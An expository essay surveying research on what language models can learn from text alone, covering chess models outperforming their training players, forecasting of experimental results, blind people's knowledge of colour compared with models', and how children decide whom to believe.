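The arithmetic of voting suggests that a model could outperform every one of its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They started from about a billion online games and discarded those with players rated above a chosen ceiling. They then trained a model to predict the written record of the moves, one character at a time, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. To measure its strength, they had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, and counted a game as lost if the model failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

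Chess ratings rise with playing strength. A model trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, and so did a model trained on games by players rated no higher than 1300. A third model, trained on games by players rated no higher than 1500, did not surpass those players.

The successes required a very low temperature. With plain sampling, the model imitates a randomly chosen player at each move, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its expected result can't exceed that of the best player in the data. The model's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the highest of them. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any given position. At a low temperature, however, the model's choice of move is in effect a vote among the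 players. A weak player may play reasonably until he blunders, and if other players blunder in different places, each blunder is outvoted. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, the weakest-trained model's rate of agreement with Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions.

The players' mistakes also have to differ from one another. In common positions, moves varied less in the games with a ceiling of 1500 than in those with lower ceilings, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

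Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of errors and say it is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. Chess records are also unusually good text because they include an opponent's response to every move and the result of the game, while few essays about diet or politics include comparable feedback.

Later work looked for other ways a model could outdo its sources. For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated writers different parts of it, and trained models on the writers' text. With 100 writers who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, a model that gave its most likely answer was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The writers' mistakes were scattered, so the correct answer could be more common than any single mistake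 without being in the majority.

Real non-experts often share their mistakes, so Abreu and colleagues also varied how closely the writers kept to subjects they knew. With enough writers who mostly kept to those subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even though each writer knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. A corpus can therefore be reliable on both law and medicine if lawyers write most of the text about law and doctors write most of the text about medicine, even if each group is wrong about the other's field.

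In their hardest test, as in the case of the mill and the church, no single writer knew both of the facts that the model had to combine. The model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guess based on which names and relations occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, its score rose above 60 per cent. Models can therefore draw conclusions that none of their sources drew. But the training text contained enough information to determine every answer, so this model remained far below the limit set by the data processing inequality.

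### Predicting results that the model has not read

If text contains regularities that its authors never stated, a model trained on it should sometimes be able to predict the result of an experiment it hasn't read about. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced a test of this called BrainBench. Each question pairs the original abstract of a recent journal article with a version whose result has been changed. Human experts chose the version they thought was genuine, and a model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. The models beat the experts, and they were right more often when the difference between the two versions was large by this measure.

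It's less clear what the models had learned. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, so success doesn't depend on reading as people do. A test of which abstract is more probable may reward knowledge of how neuroscientists write as well as knowledge of the brain.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could forecast the results of 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects. They asked it to answer as various Americans would under each experimental condition, then compared the simulated answers between conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as people's forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising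 Research Method* (2025) notes that the same method did much worse on field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey, and on differences in effect between groups such as men and women.

These scores would mean little if the results had been in the training text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen, and the correlation was about as high. Answers in the training text can seriously distort other comparisons. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked language models by their accuracy on 208 forecasting questions, some of which had been settled before the models' training data ended. It then ranked them again on 94 questions without this problem. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, while a small Llama model rose from fourteenth to sixth. With so few questions,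 some of these changes could be due to chance, but the models that fell most may have ranked higher at first partly because the answers were in their training data.

The same worry applies to *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), which reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, the sort of text models train on.

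More recent tests use results that appeared after the models' training data ended. The most thorough is Vivalt's (2026) *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments and asked them to predict the size of each effect. To guard against leaks, she cut the models off from the internet, searched for earlier announcements of the results, and asked the models to report any result they recalled. They recalled some results, but only from papers she had already excluded.

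Vivalt tested GPT-6 Astra on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much the outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Its average squared error was 39 per cent lower than that simple method's. The advantage remained when she removed the papers that each model had predicted best, which are the most likely to have leaked. Most of the models also gave fairly accurate estimates of their uncertainty. For five of the six, the ranges that should have contained the true result 80 per cent of the time did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time.

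These are good forecasts, but the task was relatively easy because most effects were modest, the plans were detailed, and economists have run many similar experiments. Models also did better when the plan was longer, which suggests that their skill comes partly from using what the researchers had written about their own study.

Results in the natural sciences have been harder to predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested models and human experts on 405 experimental results in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025. Models predicted between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, and the experts about 20 per cent. Leaks can't explain the models' low scores, since any leaks would have raised them. The experts, however, could tell which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent on results they considered unpredictable without an experiment,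 and about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent regardless of their stated confidence. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better, as they did in Vivalt's comparison.

Language models can also make predictions by combining text with measurements. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) had models predict numbers in scientific datasets from a hundred examples, with the names of the variables as a clue to how they were related. On six datasets released after the models' training data ended, five language models did about as well as the best conventional methods. Three of the datasets came from new experiments. The other three recorded trips on bicycle-hire and bus services that had published data for years, so the models may have seen similar patterns in training.

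These tests suggest that a text predictor can do more than repeat what somebody has written. They also suggest that its predictions are trustworthy in fields where many earlier reports describe similar cases. An unusual physics experiment has few such precedents, and the observation that would settle it may not exist yet.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People never write down some of the observations they act on every day. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that wanted to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that other scientists had already built and described in print. He reported in 1974 that no laboratory he knew of had built one from publications alone. The ones that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser.

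Philosophers and sociologists call the missing knowledge tacit, meaning that people use it without putting it into words. Some of it seems too obvious to write down, and some is skill, such as knowing by feel when a screw is tight enough. The builders of a laser may also not know which features make it work, in which case even the most helpful author would leave out the important ones.

The case shows that certain articles were not enough for certain readers, but not that no text could have been enough. If the missing detail was the length of a wire, somebody who had read enough about electrical discharges might have worked it out. Language models also train on manuals, forum posts and builders' complaints, where people explain things that journal articles leave out. But a learner who has only text can't acquire a skill that nobody has described and that doesn't follow from anything people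 have described.

Leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory procedure, but these tests don't measure hands-on skill or whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model and follow it. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), to test whether using language models improves novices' practical work in the laboratory.

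Because a trial of this kind randomly assigns who uses a model, it can measure how much the model's help changes what novices achieve at the bench, but not how much laboratory knowledge the training text contains. Novices with a model might do no better than the others because the model lacks the knowledge, because they don't know what to ask, or because they understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. If they did better, the model might have supplied only textbook facts, while the novices learned the tacit part from their own failed attempts. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what newer ones could contribute.

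A novice who asks a model for help also has to put her problem into words. If she doesn't notice that the liquid in her dish has turned cloudy, she won't mention it, and the model will lack that information, just as readers of the flood story were never told about the diesel.

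## Knowing about colour and other sensory facts through language alone

If the flood reporter had written that the water was brown, most of her readers would have drawn on their own memories of brown things. A reader blind from birth has no such memories. She knows about brown only from other people's words and what she can work out with their help, so she is the nearest human case to a learner who has only testimony about a subject. The philosopher John Locke thought such a person could learn little about colour. He argued that a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow and still suppose that "yellow" meant the way they feel.

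### What blind adults know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people served as a reference group for some tasks. Participants read animals' names on cards, in Braille or print, and ordered the cards by size and then by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. In two other tasks, they picked which of three animals differed most in shape from the others, and said whether an animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

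The groups agreed about a good deal. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos, though few blind people can have felt their way around either. Agreement in the sorting task depended on what they were sorting by:

| Sorted by | Correlation between the two groups | Average blind person's correlation with the sighted group | Average sighted person's correlation with the sighted group | Ease of description |
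|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last column is an index of how easily sighted people describe their piles, and it rises when they use few words and choose the same words as one another. Kim and colleagues doubt that blind people learn appearances mainly by remembering descriptions, because blind people should then do best on whatever sighted people describe most easily. Colour was the easiest to describe, since "black and white" covers pandas, skunks, zebras and killer whales, yet blind and sighted people disagreed about it most. They agreed most about shape, which sighted people described at length and inconsistently.

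Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers. Colour is harder to infer, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common.

The blind participants' mistakes fit this account. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65 per cent of sighted participants picked the parrot as the odd one out in shape, while 63 per cent of blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But reasoning from the kind of animal worked better than looking when the question was whether sharks have scales. They do, but the scales are too fine to see easily, and 55 per cent of blind participants answered correctly, compared with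 20 per cent of sighted participants.

### Inference, descriptions and word patterns

The argument assumes that if people can easily describe a colour, they will mention it. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, checked this in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one, and only a quarter of all colour mentions were of the usual colour. People say "white elephant" but seldom say that elephants are grey. Blind people may do badly on colour because the descriptions they hear are misleading. Ostarek and colleagues add that inference from kind can't be the whole explanation, since a blind person must first learn which animals are birds, and probably learns that from words too.

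She may also learn from words without anyone describing the animal to her. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, used simple programs that learn to represent words by predicting which other words surround them. The programs have no machinery for inference, but the distances between their representations of animal names correlated with how blind and sighted people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. The representations also captured biological relationships, which suggests one way to learn which animals are birds. For words such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle", an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.90 between blind and sighted people's judgements. The programs' results correlated with those judgements at 0.63 for blind people and 0.59 for sighted people.

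Kim and colleagues replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that they had meant to ask how people learn from language, not to deny that it was a source. They pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than either group did with the programs, which also made mistakes that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. They expected that programs, too, would learn appearance better if they made inferences from one animal to another.

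Kim and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule out Locke's explanation of why shape is easier than colour, which is that blind people have felt shapes but have never experienced colour in any form. But the programs had never felt anything and also captured shape much better than colour, so touch isn't necessary for that pattern to appear, though it may still contribute to it in people.

Later studies asked not only what colour particular things are but why they have those colours. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes research from the same university in which blind people, like sighted people, understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Arbitrary facts about colour are harder for blind people to learn. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman,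 Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which every sighted participant labelled bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half the blind participants did.

### Two stores of colour knowledge

Brain imaging suggests that sighted people also keep some colour knowledge in a form that doesn't depend on sight. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, compared sighted people with people blind from birth or soon after. Some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in the sighted, while a region in the upper front part of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups. They concluded that the brain holds at least two forms of such knowledge, one from the senses and another from language and reasoning.

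Sighted people therefore probably learn about colour from words too. Alfonso Caramazza, a member of Wang's team, said in a Harvard news article (2019) that a blind person learns about red the way "you and I learn about quarks". The comparison supports the defenders of language models, because most people who know that quarks exist learned about them only through language.

The two stores may not be fully separate. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* (2025) reports that the colour knowledge in people's visual cortex depends on a link with the language system. But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found that macaques represent the colours of objects despite having no developed language system. A brain can evidently store colour knowledge without language, but in people language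 seems to affect what the visual store contains. These findings don't show whether a language model's weights resemble either store.

### Guessing how colourful an object is

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours would help one object in each pair serve its purpose, but would be irrelevant or distracting in the other.

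Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for the objects that benefit from having more. An average sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and an average blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with both the blind and the sighted participants' estimates. When the researchers looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 resembled the blind participants (0.60) more than the sighted ones (0.23, which could be chance).

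The participants also explained their answers. One blind participant reasoned that a manual would need a single colour so that its owner could find it among other booklets. A sighted participant said that, in their experience, manuals weren't very colourful. GPT-4 referred to the manuals "I've seen", although it cannot have seen any. That phrase is common in text written by sighted people, so the explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached its estimate.

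GPT-4 does better than many blind people on plain colour facts, such as that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. Hauptman and colleagues attribute such successes to the vast amount of text and memory available to a model. Smaller models sometimes make the errors one would expect from the subtitles, such as calling bananas green, because writers mention a banana's colour mostly when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues take this example from *Learning about color from language* by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), who also report that many people blind from birth share sighted people's associations between colours and adjectives, such as red with hot and blue with cold.

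### Judging tones, tastes and colours from their descriptions

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked how much of the perceptual world a reader could recover from text. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar two stimuli are, such as two colours or two musical notes, and compared the ratings with people's. The models received written descriptions. For colours these were hex codes, the six-character codes that tell a screen how much red, green and blue light to emit. Each prompt also included three examples of human ratings, to show the model what kind of answer to give. The best correlation for each kind of stimulus was:

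| Stimuli | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The lower figures are less disappointing given how inconsistent some of the human ratings were. When Marjieh and colleagues split the people who had judged consonants into two halves, the halves' ratings had a correlation of only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The models also reproduced the colour wheel and the tendency of Western listeners to hear notes an octave apart as especially similar.

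However, the three highest scores are for stimuli that can be described well with numbers. A reader who knows nothing about light can see that the codes FF0000 and FE0000 are close together, and can tell that 72 decibels is closer to 73 than to 74. Such arithmetic doesn't help with the sound of an oboe. The octave result is harder to explain by arithmetic, since similarity jumps at twelve semitones, where distance alone would predict a further decline. But books on music discuss octaves at length.

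A second experiment depended less on distances between codes. The models and 154 people chose names for 330 colours from a list of 15, in English or Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, and GPT-4 divided the same codes differently in the two languages, much as Russian speakers do. But in English, "turquoise" was GPT-4's main choice for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people.

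### Where agreement with people runs out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 features. Seven features were not directly sensory, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much one experiences something with the legs or the torso. Four models rated the same words under the same instructions.

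People don't agree perfectly about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. They counted the features on which the model did not do detectably worse:

| Model | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Movement features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
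| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues class GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images too. A model's ratings could still correlate with people's even where the table shows a zero. In the preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of how much people experience things with their feet and legs correlated with human ratings at 0.38, compared with more than 0.90 for ratings of whether a word is pleasant. The correlation may be lower for movement because people seldom write down which parts of the body they use, such as the torso when a character in a novel picks a flower.

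The images' contribution is less clear. Xu and colleagues found that the image-trained models were closer to people on features related to vision, but Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour. GPT-4 beat the average of the other models by 0.15 on colour, but also by 0.16 on pitch and taste, which images should hardly help with, so Marjieh and colleagues credited richer text. Researchers also disagree about how GPT-4 was trained. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, and its developer, OpenAI, has published too little for outsiders to isolate the effect of images. A convincing test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

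Newer models still differ from people. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but that GPT-4o, which handles images and sound as well as text, rated words higher than people did for hearing, touch and bodily sensation. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including leading ones, on abstract concepts. When people list what an abstract word brings to mind, they often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers on the same task differed greatly and consistently from people's, although earlier studies had found that models can approximate people's sensory and emotional ratings of words. A search inside Google's Gemma models did find evidence of internal features related to sensation and feeling. So models may contain more of this information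 than they use unprompted, and a test that asks only for ratings may make them look more like people than they are.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that text cannot teach meaning is about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but knows no English taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then she describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how the other islander got on with building it. The octopus has never seen a coconut and can only send a vague, admiring reply. Finally, a bear attacks her and she asks how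 to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus has no useful advice.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They support this with two claims in the octopus story. The first is that the octopus will eventually fail to pass as one of the friends. This prediction has held up poorly for language models, because chatbots readily suggest what to do about a bear. The octopus has less to learn from than a language model does. It receives only what the two friends say to each other over the cable, and they have no reason to describe coconuts they can both see. A model's training text includes botany, recipes and advice from people who have encountered bears. The work on animals and colours shows that even simple programs can recover facts about appearance from such text, including some that few writers state outright.

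The second claim is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The findings are less damaging to this claim. Suppose the octopus has read everything ever written about colour and then sees colours for the first time, on a plain red card and a plain green one. It knows that red is closer to orange than to green, and that blood is red and grass is green, but it couldn't work out from this which card is red. But if someone named just a few colours for it, it could use the relations it had learned from text to identify the rest.

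A model can also produce a red patch without having seen one, by writing a hex code that a screen displays as red. This works because engineers have already connected the code to the colour. Similarly, an islander might build a catapult from the octopus's messages even though the octopus didn't know what a catapult was.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and a correlation with colour ratings can't show that a model grasps an intention. They limit their conclusion to systems trained on form alone, so it doesn't cover models trained on pictures with captions. (Mandelkern and Linzen raised the question of inherited reference, which is whether the octopus's "coconut" might still refer to coconuts because the islanders' does.) But the experiments do count against a stronger conclusion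 that readers often draw from the octopus story, that a learner from text can know nothing about what the words describe.

### One missing sense and no senses at all

According to Xu and colleagues, some researchers argue that language can serve as a substitute body for a model, and compare the model's position to a blind person's knowledge of colour. The comparison is wrong if it treats the two as equally cut off from the world. A blind person lacks one sense, but has touched, heard, smelled, tasted and moved among things since infancy. She can also learn by touch many of the properties that sighted people learn by looking. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) calls these properties "remappable" and gives size and shape as examples. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that touch makes up for some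 of the visual content missing from blind people's concepts. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind people made gestures for objects that people can handle about as often as sighted people did. For example, a blind person may begin miming a banana by peeling it. Blind people made fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and other things that people can't handle.

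Colour is the fairest basis for comparing blind people with language models, because it can't be felt or heard. But blind people bring a lot of other experience to colour words. They know that a smell belongs to an object and that only the nose detects it, so they have a model for a property that only the eyes detect. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, understood that colour is a property of physical objects and that people perceive it only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white and that her dog was golden. When blind adults reason that a children's book needs bright pictures to hold a child's attention, they draw on their own experience with children.

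The evidence from blind people shows that someone can learn a lot about visible things without sight, but it cannot show that a learner could manage without any senses. The best evidence on that question comes from text-trained models, and it is mixed. These models recover many relations among colours and sounds, but much less about movement.

A blind person can also ask questions. If she asks a friend what colour a sock is, the answer is testimony, but it is about a sock she is holding and can compare with others by touch. If she hears someone mention a white elephant, she can ask whether elephants are usually white. A model in pretraining is trained on the phrase "white elephant" thousands of times and can't ask anyone, so it learns that elephants are grey only if enough writers say so or if it can infer it from other things they wrote.

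## How people decide whom and what to believe

A blind woman who asks a friend the colour of her sock can't see whether he is right, but she can consider whether he is colour-blind or fond of practical jokes, and whether she remembers buying socks of that colour. Sighted people are in the same position with most of what they hear. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), the title phrase refers to the abilities that let a hearer judge a speaker and a claim before believing. If people have these abilities and use them well, they can learn a great deal from claims they never check.

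### Why hearers have to be hard to fool

Sperber and colleagues grant that other people are mistaken no more often than the hearer is, and that they know things she doesn't. If mistakes were the only risk, she might do well to believe everyone. The greater risk is that speakers have interests of their own. The hearer wants the truth, but a speaker wants to influence her in some way, such as getting her to buy something, and a falsehood may do that better than the truth.

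Suppose a hearer gains g by believing a true statement and loses l by believing a false one. If a share p of what she hears is true, believing all of it pays only when

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)

If wrong directions waste three times as much of a traveller's time as right ones save, she gains from following directions only if more than three-quarters of them are right. Speakers who could mislead her freely would do so whenever it suited them. Once the share of right directions fell below three-quarters, she would do better to ignore them, and speakers would have no reason to give any. People do talk constantly, so Sperber and colleagues infer that hearers tell true claims from false ones well enough to make listening worthwhile on average.

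They compare this with walking down a crowded street. People trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing that they do. People can be vigilant in this way and still trust one another, just not blindly.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has questioned this account. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defended the view that hearers' vigilance largely explains why speakers are honest. One difficulty is that, according to Sperber and colleagues, even trained people struggle to detect lies from a speaker's manner, including those told by three-year-olds. But hearers can deter a liar without catching him in the act. A man who sells a lame horse as sound may fool the buyer that day, but she will soon find out and tell her neighbours. This deterrent works only for lies that somebody eventually discovers,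 so vigilance towards speakers still depends on some checking.

### Judging the speaker and judging the claim

A reliable speaker has to know the subject and be willing to share what she knows. Both conditions vary with the occasion. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Keeping track of these differences takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form very fast. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov (2006) showed people photographs of faces, some for a tenth of a second, and asked how trustworthy each person was. Ratings made after a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, though this does not show that either set of ratings was accurate.

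A hearer can also judge the claim itself by comparing it with what she already believes. If she thinks that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells her that he is 22, she must doubt either Lucy or her own belief about Gil's job, because medical training takes many years. She can't compare every new claim with everything she believes. Sperber and colleagues propose that she uses only the few beliefs she has already called to mind to understand the sentence. This takes little extra effort, but she misses any conflict with her other beliefs.

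A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument. Suppose Andy thinks that his friend Steve has no girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve does have one, and points out that he has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the trips himself, and he can decide whether they support her conclusion without taking her word for it. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people evolved the ability to reason mainly for such exchanges, in which speakers try to convince hearers who are wary of being convinced too easily. This would explain why people find reasons for their own side much more readily than reasons against it.

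Readers seem to compare claims with their knowledge whether or not they intend to. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites experiments in which readers slowed down at statements that contradicted what they knew, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. Kubsch adds that vigilance takes more than noticing a conflict, since a reader may still let a fluent and confident message override her doubts.

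### Children who remember who was right

From a very early age, children judge what they hear. Sperber and colleagues cite evidence that 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. Children find it harder to judge claims about things they have never come across.

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children on whom young children trust. In the first, children watched one person name familiar objects correctly and another make mistakes like calling a ball a shoe. The two people then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate speaker and believed her answer, but three-year-olds showed no preference. In the second experiment, one speaker knew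 the names of the familiar objects and the other did not. Both age groups trusted the one who knew.

Two years later, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues made the first task easier in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*. According to Corriveau and Harris (2009) in *Choosing your informant*, the speakers stayed in the same places, the experimenter repeated what each had said, and there was one more familiar object to name. Three-year-olds now preferred the accurate speaker too. Pasquini and colleagues discuss Koenig and Harris's suggestion that children of this age can't represent a speaker's false belief, but the earlier difficulty may have been partly in remembering who said what. When both speakers made some mistakes, four-year-olds still preferred the one who made fewer, but three-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker only if that speaker had been right every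 time.

In all these experiments, children already knew what a ball is called, so they could tell which speaker was right. They then relied on the accurate speaker for a name they couldn't check. A child can therefore learn much more from other people by using the little she knows to choose whom to believe.

But the children had two speakers to choose from, and a child who prefers the accurate speaker might still believe the inaccurate one if nobody else were there. Vikram Jaswal's experiments suggest that very young children often would. In *Believing What You're Told* (2010), he reported that two-and-a-half-year-olds repeatedly trusted an adult who contradicted an event they had just seen, even when they had something to gain by ignoring her. In another study that year, he and his colleagues had a woman tell three-year-olds the wrong location of a sticker, and the children kept searching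 where she said, trial after trial. When she instead silently put an arrow on the wrong place, children soon learned to look in the other one, so they seem especially ready to believe speech.

Other results make children of this age look more independent. In versions of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which several people confidently give the same wrong answer, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw, according to Sperber and colleagues. The results may differ because children find it easier to trust what they can see than what they remember. Jaswal's toddlers were also more sceptical when they could see that the adult was wrong while she was speaking. By the age of four, most children can disbelieve even a speaker they have learned to trust. An abstract on PhilArchive, an index of philosophical papers, describes two experiments in which four-year-olds trusted the speaker who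 had been accurate so far, but most ignored him if he contradicted what they had seen themselves.

### Children who could find out for themselves

A child who hears something surprising could check whether it is true. To learn how often children do this, Samuel Ronfard, Paul Harris and others have used five Russian dolls of different sizes. An adult asks which doll is heaviest, and the child points to the biggest. The adult falsely tells some children that the smallest is the heaviest, and asks again. She then leaves the child alone with the dolls for a minute, comes back and repeats the question.

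Ronfard, Ünlütabak and colleagues, in *Preschoolers in Belarus and Turkey accept an adult’s counter-intuitive claim*, tried this with children aged roughly three to six. The results for those who heard the false claim were:

| | Belarus (41 children) | Turkey (39 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Still chose the biggest doll just after hearing the claim | 13% | 10% |
| Lifted both the biggest and the smallest doll while alone | 24% | 28% |
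| Chose the biggest doll when the adult came back | 27% | 28% |

Children who heard the false claim were not significantly more likely to pick up the dolls than children who heard the truth. Some children who tested the claim still agreed with the adult. Of the 21 children in the two countries who lifted both dolls, 11 did not say afterwards that the biggest was the heaviest.

The Turkish children might only have been polite, so they also played a game in which they could win candy by choosing a doll heavy enough to lift it on a balance scale. Of the 39 children who had heard the false claim, 23 tried the smallest doll first, so most of them apparently believed it. After seeing that doll fail, many switched to the biggest one on their second try, so they could learn from evidence even though they had not looked for it.

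In the original 2018 study, Chinese schoolchildren explored the dolls more after hearing the false claim than the true one, while preschoolers rarely explored. *Testing What You're Told* (Ronfard, Chen and Harris, 2021) extended the comparison to 299 American and Chinese children. Ronfard, Ünlütabak and colleagues report that schoolchildren in the United States and Hong Kong tested the claim more often if the adult had moved the dolls closer before leaving, but this hint made no difference to preschoolers. Politeness may therefore hold back some older children, while younger ones may not realise that they could test the claim, or know how to.

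The most recent experiment with the dolls also shows that testing depends on who is speaking. In *The Quest for Truth*, St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025) tested 144 children aged five to seven in Toronto. About 87 per cent accepted the false claim at first, whether the adult had a local or a foreign accent. Left alone, 72 per cent of the children with a locally accented adult lifted the smallest doll and at least one other, compared with 48 per cent of those with a foreign-accented adult. Afterwards, 38 per cent of the local-accent group and 59 per cent of the foreign-accent group still endorsed the claim. This is the opposite of what we would expect if children distrusted foreigners and checked what they distrusted. However, only four women played the adult, two with each accent, so their personal manner could account for part of the difference.

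Children also get better at working out how to test a claim. The Society for Research in Child Development summarises a study in which researchers asked children how they would investigate surprising claims. Six- and seven-year-olds were more likely than younger children to suggest touching only the rock when the claim was about a rock, and touching both objects when the claim compared a rock with a sponge. As its title indicates, *When children can explain why they believe a claim* found that children who could give reasons for believing a claim also suggested better tests of it.

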